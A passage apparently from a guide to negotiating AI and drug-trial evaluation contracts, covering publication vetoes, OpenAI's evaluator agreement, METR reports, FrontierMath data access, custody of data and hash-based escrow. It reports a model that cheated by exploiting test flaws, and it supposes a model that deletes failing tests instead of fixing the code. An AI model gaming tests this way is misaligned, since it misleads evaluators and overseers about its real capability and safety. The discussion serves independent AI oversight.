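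The vendors reasonably worry about unfair tests, because a database can run many times slower with the wrong settings and a competitor may choose them on purpose. But the clause also blocks careful tests, which leaves buyers with figures that the vendor has produced or approved.

Courts have rarely ruled on these clauses. The best-known decision is *People v. Network Associates*, a 2003 New York case against a maker of security software. The company told customers they could not publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its permission, and it had demanded a retraction from a magazine that reviewed its firewall. The state's attorney general sued. The judge ordered the company to stop using the wording because it presented the ban among "rules and regulations" and could mislead customers about the ban's legal force. She did not decide that every ban on publishing tests is invalid,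 so a vendor with clearer wording could still try to enforce one.

In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many bans on reviews that companies impose on individuals through standard terms. An evaluator that negotiates its own contract can't count on that protection. Some cloud companies have set a more useful precedent for negotiators by replacing the ban with conditions. A customer may publish a test of their services if the customer includes enough detail for others to repeat it and allows the company to test the customer's own products in return. These conditions address the company's worry about unfair tests and leave the decision to publish with the customer.

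### Choosing between a veto and no review

An approval right makes most sense when the sponsor wants a private diagnosis, because its engineers may speak more freely about what went wrong. This is ordinary consulting, and it is harmless as long as the sponsor doesn't later present it as an independent evaluation. The contract can prevent that by barring the sponsor from mentioning the evaluation publicly unless the evaluator is free to publish its findings.

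Some sponsors, including OpenAI in 2025, ask for a narrower approval right that covers only accuracy and confidentiality, since a later correction can't fully repair the damage from an error or a leak. But Knoll's president also cited accuracy to defend blocking the Synthroid study, saying it was flawed and would have endangered millions of patients. If an evaluator accepts such a right, the contract should name a neutral expert who decides within a few days whether a refusal fits the agreed grounds. The evaluator should be free to publish unless the expert upholds the refusal.

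A right to review the findings still lets the sponsor point out mistakes, and it restricts the evaluator less than a right to stop publication. Even Dong's team made numerous changes to accommodate Boots. But Boots showed that a sponsor can keep commenting for as long as it has objections. The University of California's policy allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if someone was filing a patent application. The contract needs both a deadline and a sentence saying that the evaluator alone decides how to respond to comments. Without that sentence, the evaluator may be bound by a clause like those in 13 of the Danish trials, which required investigators to comply with the sponsor's comments.

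Giving the sponsor notice of publication without sharing a draft suits an evaluator that expects the sponsor to dispute the wording. The sponsor then can't correct errors before publication, but the evaluator can catch many of them by asking factual questions during the work, without revealing its conclusions. In a test of a smoke alarm, for example, the laboratory could ask the manufacturer to confirm the wiring before counting any failures.

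If the findings are published without company review, readers can be sure that the sponsor had no hand in the text. This is a strong advantage when the evaluator has used only a product that anyone can buy and has no secrets to reveal. Skipping review is a poor choice when the evaluator has spent weeks with internal records, because an error or a leaked security detail would reach the public before anyone at the company had seen it.

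For most evaluations that rely on secret material, a short sponsor review with non-binding comments is probably the best compromise. A separate redaction clause can protect particular secrets, so the sponsor doesn't need power over the whole report. Refusing a veto is not unusual. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not let an industry sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish.

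Sponsors have a good reason to delay publication when an evaluator is only one part of a larger study. Suppose 20 hospitals test a drug that does nothing, and each checks its own patients with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. On average, one hospital will find a "significant" effect by chance. If it publishes first, doctors may believe a result that the pooled data would have contradicted. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-hospital trial whose investigators generally may not publish their own site's results before the results from all sites are out.

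This is a sound reason to make a single site wait, but it doesn't justify a permanent veto. The same trial's protocol also requires the sponsor's written approval for publication, and the argument about pooling doesn't justify that. Kasenda and colleagues accept restrictions on partial results only for a limited time, such as until the main results are published. A contract can add a fixed date after which each site may publish anyway, so the sponsor can't block every site by never releasing the pooled result. The argument doesn't apply to an evaluator that designed and ran its entire test itself, because there is no larger result to wait for.

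Olivieri's case suggests that, whatever position the parties choose, the evaluator must be able to warn people who face a serious danger, and the relevant authorities, without waiting for the sponsor's consent. The sponsor can reasonably ask to be told first if that would not delay the warning.

The evaluator should also settle who will pay for its lawyers before it signs. Dong had only lawyers' reassurances, which were worth little once a large sale was at stake. A university can promise in writing to defend its staff, but a small evaluation organisation has no such backer, and a claim like the one Immune Response made could bankrupt it even if it won. Such an organisation could ask the sponsor to agree not to seek damages over any report it publishes in line with the contract.

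## Reading an AI company's evaluation agreement clause by clause

Outsiders rarely see the contract behind an AI evaluation. On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release. One paragraph grants a right to publish, but the definitions in another remove most of that right.

### Terms before the excerpts

METR had even fewer rights when it first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later explained that all of this work was under NDA and that it had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings outside the companies. It gave this as one reason why nobody should say it had audited either model. The lack of responsibility matters too, because an evaluator that may publish but doesn't have to can still withhold a bad result to stay on good terms with the sponsor.

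OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the testers had not seen the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks). Readers needed to know about both limits, but OpenAI could choose whether to publish them.

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies what publication terms they gave outside evaluators. Elon Musk's xAI had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model, so it had no terms to report. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked four options, including a promise to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. But it wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators and preferred not to name them. An outsider therefore can't tell which terms applied to whom, or whether any evaluation had taken place.

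OpenAI's answers were more specific. Evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but results from testing before release were under NDA or needed approval. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards.

### What the excerpts say

OpenAI published three passages and called them illustrative. The evaluator is the "Supplier" in two and the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in the third, so the passages probably come from more than one contract. An evaluator may have agreed to only some of this wording.

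The first passage lets the evaluator use its "work product" for research and academic publication, provided that the use is not commercial, it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing before "any publication or disclosure". The excerpts don't define work product, but in contracts like this the term usually covers whatever the supplier produces on the job, such as an evaluator's scripts, scores, notes and drafts. Either the evaluator "retains" the right to use this material or OpenAI "licenses back" the right. The phrase "licenses back" suggests that OpenAI owns the results under some contracts.

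The ban on commercial use might hardly matter to a university researcher, but it is a greater concern for a company that sells evaluations. Such a company's reports also advertise its services, and it is unclear from the passage whether that makes them commercial.

The second passage defines confidential information to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's technology, research and business. It also includes the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator's findings are therefore confidential as soon as it produces them. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it.

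The first passage adds "Non-Public Models" and their outputs to the definition, meaning models that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. This date helps the evaluator because a model that was secret during testing in March may be on sale by May. However, the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model. Evaluators often test an early snapshot, or a version without the usual safeguards, that customers never receive. Under this wording, those results stay confidential even after the model launches.

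Under the third passage, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exception has a legitimate purpose, because if OpenAI let the duty lapse, a court might decide that it had stopped protecting the secret. But the excerpts don't name anyone to decide what counts as a trade secret, and an evaluator that guesses wrong could face a lawsuit.

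The two-year limit works well enough for a document that OpenAI hands over on a particular day. It is harder to apply to the evaluator's own findings, because OpenAI never disclosed them to the evaluator, so it isn't clear when the two years begin. Two years is also a long time in this field. METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and on GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later.

The third passage has a more generous exception for noncommercial research publications, which may include any information OpenAI has approved in writing, or results from a version that is "generally available to the public". The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but none of the excerpts allows it to warn the authorities of a danger on its own initiative.

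### Three invented findings

Suppose an evaluator whose contract contains all three passages gives a released model 200 faulty programs to repair, and in 18 cases the model deletes the test that exposed the fault instead of fixing the fault. The third passage exempts this result from confidentiality because the model is generally available. But the first passage still requires "review and approval in writing", with no exception for released models, so the evaluator should assume that it needs approval to publish. If the contract contained only the third passage, the evaluator could publish the result noncommercially without asking.

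Someone who never signed the contract and has seen none of OpenAI's secrets may be able to get around the problem by repeating the test with an ordinary customer account. OpenAI's survey answer suggests that the company would not object, and the third passage exempts information developed independently by people without access to its secrets.

The same evaluator finds that an unreleased model deletes the test in 64 of 200 cases. It cannot publish this without written approval because the agreement covers "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof". Releasing the model would allow publication only if customers got the version the evaluator had tested. If OpenAI fixed most of the problem before launch, the earlier result would remain confidential, and readers would not learn how recently the fault had been common. If OpenAI abandoned the model, the evaluator might be able to publish once the two-year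 limit had passed. OpenAI could reply that the failure rate was a trade secret, but that argument would be weak if the number revealed nothing about how it had built the model.

Third, the contract lets OpenAI end the evaluator's access at any time without giving a reason. Readers judging the evaluator's independence would want to know this, but the evaluator may not tell them without OpenAI's permission, because "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" are confidential. Anyone may quote the excerpts that OpenAI has published, but the evaluator could be disclosing something new if it confirmed whether its own contract includes a particular clause.

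### How OpenAI has used its approval right

OpenAI sometimes lets an evaluator describe the terms it worked under. On the day OpenAI published the excerpts, METR stated in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it had worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR used the same wording in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the approval right was still in force seven months later.

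In a footnote to the June report, METR (2026) wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential information, not for approving conclusions about safety. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone.

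The known redactions were modest. When a reader asked about METR's earlier report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed them: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions.

OpenAI also approved some unflattering findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. For example, the model exploited flaws in a test to find the expected answer. METR's main measurement estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The cheating made this measurement almost useless, because the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as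 success.

These reports are good evidence that OpenAI doesn't block everything it dislikes, but they can't show how often it blocks a report, because the public would not see a blocked one. METR was also relying on an understanding that the contract did not guarantee, much as Betty Dong had relied on her university lawyers' reassurances.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Despite their promises in September, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, two people told Reuters anonymously. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies were also considering having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. Reuters had also seen an existing contract whose wording could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential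 information without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that it was not accurate to say it sought significant control in all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. The reply confirms part of the Reuters account. An evaluator's inexperience is a good reason for the company to comment on a draft, but it doesn't justify a veto. New evaluators are also the most likely to accept a veto, since they have the least bargaining power and the most to gain from another invitation.

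OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But if confidential information still includes the evaluator's work product, as it did in the 2025 excerpts, OpenAI could redact any finding in the report.

The terms had improved for some evaluators by December 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, though evaluators in its lowest access tier still needed approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let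 OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Transluce's agreement keeps the restriction on non-public models, so Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Safety researchers complained that the November agreements gave less access than OpenAI had promised. The company replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Until such standards exist, an evaluator has good reason to bring its own draft contract.

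### Wording to ask for instead

The replacements below are starting points for a lawyer, and the periods in them are negotiable.

| Restrictive clause | Wording to ask for | What the sponsor would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Research publications must be noncommercial | "Payment for the evaluation, or the evaluator's sale of similar services, does not make a report commercial." | Very little. It could still forbid the evaluator to sell the report. |
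| The sponsor must approve publication in writing | "The sponsor may comment on a draft within 14 days. The evaluator alone decides what to publish, subject to the agreed redactions." | The power to stop a report that it considers wrong. It would have to persuade the evaluator or reply in public. |
| Work product is confidential | "The evaluator's methods, results and conclusions are not confidential, except for any sponsor secret they reveal." | The chance to keep faults private. Customers and competitors could learn about them. |
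| Results from non-public models are confidential | "After a model's release, the evaluator may publish findings from every version it tested, if it identifies the version." | Control over whether the public hears about faults that it fixed before launch. |
| Confidentiality lasts two years from disclosure | "For any finding that remains confidential, the two years begin on the last day of testing." | The ability to argue for a later starting date. |
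| Trade secrets stay confidential indefinitely | "The sponsor will identify trade secrets in writing within ten days of sharing them. Failure rates and conclusions about risk are not trade secrets." | Protection under this clause for secrets that it fails to identify in time. |
| The contract's terms are confidential | "The evaluator may publish the terms on payment, access, review and publication." | Bargaining power, because the next evaluator could ask for the same terms. |

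The sponsor will probably object most to publishing findings about unreleased models. Such findings may reveal to competitors what the company is building, and readers may assume that the product behaves like a tested version without safeguards. The evaluator can address this confusion by identifying the version it tested, but competitors may still learn about the company's plans. If the sponsor never releases the model, the evaluator could offer to wait six months and then publish only its findings about risk, without the model's name or any details of its training. The sponsor would still lose some secrecy about its research, but the public could learn about dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

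In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no other information important to its conclusions was redacted. An evaluator could ask for the right to print a similar statement and to change it if it stops being true. This would make it harder for the sponsor to remove important evidence without readers noticing.

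An evaluator that can win only one of these changes should usually choose the one on work product. Without it, the sponsor could still redact anything it had lost the power to veto. The sponsor may respond by sharing fewer documents, so the evaluator should get the records it needs listed in the contract before conceding anything in return.

The contract should also specify which clause prevails when two conflict, as they did over the released model that deleted tests. One sentence is enough: "If this agreement's terms conflict, the clause on the evaluator's right to publish prevails." The sponsor could no longer benefit from ambiguity, so its lawyers will want to read that clause carefully before they agree.

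## Deciding who holds the data, test questions and records

A right to publish does little for an evaluator who can't keep or check the evidence. Suppose the smoke alarm laboratory may publish anything, but it runs the tests at the manufacturer's site and the readings stay on the manufacturer's computers. Its staff leave with only a note that 6 of 50 alarms stayed silent. If the manufacturer later insists the number was 2, the laboratory can't prove otherwise, and its lawyer may advise it not to publish. It also can't tell readers whether the six alarms came from the same batch.

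Custody means physical and legal control of the data, test questions and records, and a contract should settle custody separately for each kind of material. Someone else can recalculate the result from raw data, such as sensor readings or a model's answers. Test questions need protection before and after the test, because a sponsor that has them early can prepare its product for them. The analysis code turns answers into scores, and since the evaluator normally writes it, the sponsor has little claim to it. Logs record which version the evaluator tested and what happened, but they usually sit on the sponsor's servers, and the first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood were incomplete. Custody of devices matters because the owner of a laptop can usually inspect or wipe it, and OpenAI has had evaluators work on company-issued laptops.

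An AI evaluator may also need to keep using the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that repeating a test independently requires access to the same model even after the company has replaced it. If the evaluator keeps every answer but loses access to the model, it can show what the model answered, but nobody can check whether the model would answer the same way again.

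### How sponsors hold trial data

Most large drug trials run at many hospitals. Each hospital records its patients' results and sends them to a central database, which the sponsor or its contractor usually runs. An investigator therefore holds only a small part of the evidence, and in a blinded trial doesn't know which patients got the drug. The investigators depend on the sponsor for everything else, as James Kahn's team did when Immune Response withheld part of the Remune data.

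The sponsor owned all the data in 20 of the 42 Danish trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues examined, and the investigators owned them in 6. The documents for the other 16 were unclear about ownership. The investigators did not clearly own the data in any of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored. A sponsor that owns the data can still hand over a full copy, so ownership matters less than whether the contract guarantees access.

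Medical journal editors have tried to secure investigators' access to study data. In *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), a statement first published in 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) complained that some investigators never saw the raw data. Many accepted this because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else. The editors refused to publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data, and said they might ask an author to sign a statement of "full access to all of the data". Such a signature is easy to obtain, though, and an author can have full access without ever opening the files.

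### Keeping interim results from the sponsor

Somebody must look at a clinical trial's results while it is still running, in case the treatment is harming people. But a sponsor that sees them could stop the trial when the results happen to look good. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. A statistician prepares confidential tables comparing the treatment groups, and the committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial without revealing the numbers. The committee isn't fully independent, because the sponsor commonly appoints and pays its members and can reject their advice.

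The timing of a sponsor's access to data matters because early results fluctuate by chance. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found trials stopped early for benefit exaggerated the effect by 29%, compared with trials of the same treatments that were not stopped early. Their example is drotrecogin alfa, which regulators approved based on a trial that stopped early. A later trial found no significant benefit, and Eli Lilly withdrew the drug from the American market in 2011. In 8 of the 42 Danish trials, the sponsor could see data as they came in, and in another 20 it was unclear from the documents whether it could.

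Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows what can happen without such a committee. In July 2001 the company reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on the drug and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. This was an "on-treatment" count, which generally excludes people who die well after they stop taking the drug. According to Psaty and Kronmal (2008), this made the risk look smaller, and the company did not give the FDA its other analyses of deaths or publish them promptly. When the FDA asked about safety that December, the company revealed that one of the trials had no monitoring committee. A committee with its own access to the records could have counted deaths with and without the later ones, though nobody can know whether it would have acted sooner.

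An AI evaluator can borrow part of this arrangement by keeping its scores from the sponsor until testing ends, unless it finds an urgent danger. That keeps the sponsor from cutting off access over bad early results. This is harder than in medicine, because an unreleased model usually runs on the sponsor's own servers, where its staff could read the questions and answers unless they agree not to.

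### JAMA's rule on independent analysis

JAMA, which eventually printed Betty Dong's article, went further than asking for a signature and, from July 2005, required a statistician at an academic institution to independently analyse the data from industry-sponsored trials. The rule followed several controversies in which drug companies hid or manipulated unfavourable results.

JAMA's policy on industry-sponsored studies was unpopular from the start. Rothman and Evans argued in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006) that academics have their own biases and usually escape the scrutiny that regulators give to companies. According to HuffPost, JAMA's editor reported that some companies were telling their academic researchers to avoid the journal.

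In *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement*, Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010) counted the randomised trials JAMA published in the three years before the requirement and the three years after. Trials with any industry money or materials fell from 107 to 63, or from 60% to 47% of all its randomised trials. Over the same period, the number of such trials rose from 155 to 196 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 106 to 129 in *The Lancet*, neither of which had such a rule.

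Companies may have taken their trials elsewhere, but Wager and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they couldn't see which articles companies had submitted. They were surprised that the number of trials with joint industry and non-commercial funding also fell, from 23 to 5, since academic statisticians generally analysed those already.

JAMA dropped the rule in June 2013. Its editor, Howard Bauchner, wrote that some people saw it as a barrier to publishing important trials, and that the academic analyses had not typically led to "meaningful changes" in the results during his two years in charge. American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013) reports that no other major medical journal had adopted the rule.

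Bauchner's observation is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. A company that expects a second analysis has a reason to get the first one right, and a company with something to hide could submit to another journal. In either case, the second statistician would find little to change. The systematic review *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* cites the argument that independent analysis creates "a strong incentive for honest behaviour". Wager and colleagues didn't measure whether JAMA's articles became more reliable, so the question remains open. An evaluator that insists on full custody while its competitors don't would probably lose some work, so it would do better to agree on the condition with them first.

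### The Meta election studies

Researchers can control the text and analysis plan of a study without holding its raw data, as they did in studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, promised that the outside academics would register their plans in advance and publish in journals anyone could read. It also planned to release data without users' identities so that others could check the results, and invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment publicly.

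In one of the experiments, which covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, the researchers paid some users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election and compared them with users who deactivated for one week. The effects on polarisation were close to zero. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) state in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the paper's text, and that Meta could not block any result. The academics took no pay from the company and registered the plan the day before the deactivations began.

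These are better publication terms than most of the drug trial investigators had. But the academics never held the raw data on individual users. That would have required becoming temporary Meta employees, which they refused to do in order to stay independent. Meta's researchers worked with the raw data, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran an analysis.

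Wagner observed about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described a team that wanted data on who followed whom, which Meta refused to provide for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the article, an academic said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team turned out to be using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

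Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had privately expected to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so Wagner didn't treat the recommendation as proof of a strategy. When the first four articles appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented them as further evidence that the platforms did little harm to politics. *Science* objected to that interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

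Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model. His description is more accurate, because although the academics could decide what to say about the data, Meta paid for the project, decided which data they could have and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds.

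Even a copy of the users' data might not have settled a dispute that arose the following year. One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm arranges, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm around the election to show less untrustworthy news. If so, the experiment compared the newest-first feed with a version of the usual feed that had much less untrustworthy news than normal, and its result may not hold at other times.

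Readers need to know what the product was doing during the test. Some of Meta's emergency measures were public knowledge in 2020, but the complete record of changes to the algorithm belonged to Meta. The criticism doesn't show that the academics analysed their data badly. An AI evaluator should therefore ask for a dated list of every change to the model, its safeguards and its instructions during the evaluation.

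### FrontierMath and the sponsor's copy of the questions

In the Meta studies, the sponsor held the data. The sponsor of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, held most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the benchmark to compare AI models and announced it in November 2024. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. The mathematicians who wrote them signed NDAs, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or use common online editing tools, in case the problems leaked.

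Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions except for a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December. Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It gave those details only after an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not been told about the funding.

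Replying to that post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised and said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but hadn't done so systematically. Epoch later said that the agreement allowed it to tell contributors this much, so the contract doesn't explain why many of them didn't know that any AI company was involved.

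Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. A written promise would be easier to enforce, though outsiders would still struggle to check it. It might also leave the company free to compare dozens of experimental models on the test and keep the best, which tunes its research to the test even if no model trains on the answers.

The held-out set was meant to reveal whether OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions the company can see than on the held-out ones, it may have learned the answers. But the set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the benchmark. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote the next month that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't yet vouch for the score, although he personally believed it. Besiroglu called the set "unseen",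 but Epoch's statement describes 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions, and a company with mathematicians on staff could work out some of those answers.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the benchmark had changed since December. The gap shows why a score that only the sponsor has measured needs checking, but given these differences, it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

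Epoch later published exact counts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest tier, it could see 28 of 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 entirely to itself. These counts made it possible to compare the scores of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

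| Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and in Tier 4, the hardest tier, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. These results are reassuring about this model, but Tier 4 had only 20 held-out problems. Each one changes the score by five percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

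Keeping questions secret also means that few people can check them for errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These errors might have been found sooner if more outsiders had seen the problems, but publishing them would have ruined the test. A small panel of mathematicians who don't work for any AI company could check such a benchmark without making it public.

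Epoch promised to tell the public about industry funding and access to the data, and to tell future contributors before they took part. The benchmark's page now carries a notice that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a later collection of unsolved problems. Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers to these problems and commits to offering it uniformly, with no exclusive rights for any buyer. This removes one company's advantage over its rivals, but every buyer can still tune its models to the test.

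Epoch also withheld its questions from the developers of the system tested in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers did not see the system's working either. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. Because staff had to enter the problems into the developers' software, the method still relied on the developers' promise not to look.

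### The evaluator's duties as custodian

An evaluator that asks to keep evidence has to show that it can store it securely. At METR, only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its answers or other information about it. Staff refer to each model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where both people know which model it is. METR makes a separate private copy of its analysis code for each evaluation. It also checks new employees' backgrounds, uses mock interviews to test whether they give anything away, and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

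Some of the slips it warns about are easy to overlook, such as a calendar entry appearing on the screen outside a meeting room. Telling someone that METR has no access to one model is also a slip, because refusing to answer the same question about another model then suggests that METR has access to that one.

METR asks its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and to avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official statements. This protects secrets, but it also means the people who know most about a company can say little beyond the published report, so the report needs to include whatever readers should know.

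METR's public description of these measures focuses on preventing leaks and doesn't give a period for keeping evidence. A contract should specify one. Sponsors often want everything deleted when the work ends, which is reasonable for customers' private data. But if the evaluator also deletes the answers and scores, it can't respond when someone challenges the report a year later. It could ask to keep them in encrypted form for three years after publication, and longer if a dispute is under way.

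Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that let a sponsor share more, including on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and audit trails that record which files a visitor opened. An evaluator that gets a copy of the audit trail can also use it to prove which documents the sponsor did or didn't show it. The evaluator should have time to export its notes and results before a temporary account closes.

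### Publishing a hash and leaving a copy with a third party

An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to make later changes to its findings detectable without revealing the findings straight away. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash, or to recover a long report from its hash.

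Suppose the smoke alarm laboratory finishes its report on 3 March. Before the manufacturer sees it, the laboratory posts the report's hash on its website and in a public archive that it doesn't control. It also leaves a copy in escrow with a law firm that works for neither side. The manufacturer then points out the two wrongly wired alarms, and in April the laboratory publishes the corrected count. If it releases the March version too, anyone can check that the file's hash matches the posted one and see what changed. Readers would accept the wiring correction, but they would want an explanation if a paragraph about the overheating sensor had also disappeared.

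Blacking out the supplier's name changes the file, so its hash no longer matches. The law firm can compare the two versions and confirm that only the marked words differ. Alternatively, the laboratory can hash each section separately in March, which lets readers check every section that has no redactions. It should add a long random string to each section before hashing it and reveal the string on publication. Otherwise, a competitor could work out a short passage from its hash by guessing. For example, a sentence reporting how many of 50 alarms failed has only 51 possible versions, and a computer can hash them all in an instant.

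A matching hash proves that the exact file existed by the date the hash was posted. It can't show that the findings are correct, that the sponsor supplied complete records, or that the evaluator wrote freely before that date. A dishonest evaluator could post hashes of a mild report and a harsh one and later reveal whichever suited it, so each hash should appear in a public, numbered list with the name of the evaluation it belongs to. Posting a hash of the test questions before testing begins lets the evaluator prove later that it didn't change them after seeing the answers.

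A hash also doesn't force anyone to publish. If the sponsor has a right to approve publication and withholds approval, the public sees only a 64-character hash and knows that a report exists but not what it contains. Posting the hash may itself breach a contract that keeps the evaluation's existence secret, so the evaluator needs written permission to post it and to deposit the copy.

The escrow agreement must specify when the law firm may open the file. If the firm needs the sponsor's consent, the sponsor can block access in the very disputes the copy is meant for. It is better to let the firm open the file if an agreed arbitrator requests it, a legal order requires it, or the evaluation organisation closes. The deposit should include the raw data and logs, because the firm can confirm only the report's wording if it holds the report alone. The sponsor may object that its secrets could leak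 from one more place. The evaluator can address much of that concern by encrypting the deposit and giving the key to a second firm, so that neither firm can read the file alone.

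## Working inside the company: evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator can avoid some disputes over missing records by working where the sponsor keeps its records. An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside the sponsor's offices and systems, usually on the sponsor's computers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside teams work this way. Their chief executives had made similar promises in September, but the terms they signed were quite different.

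### What each side gains

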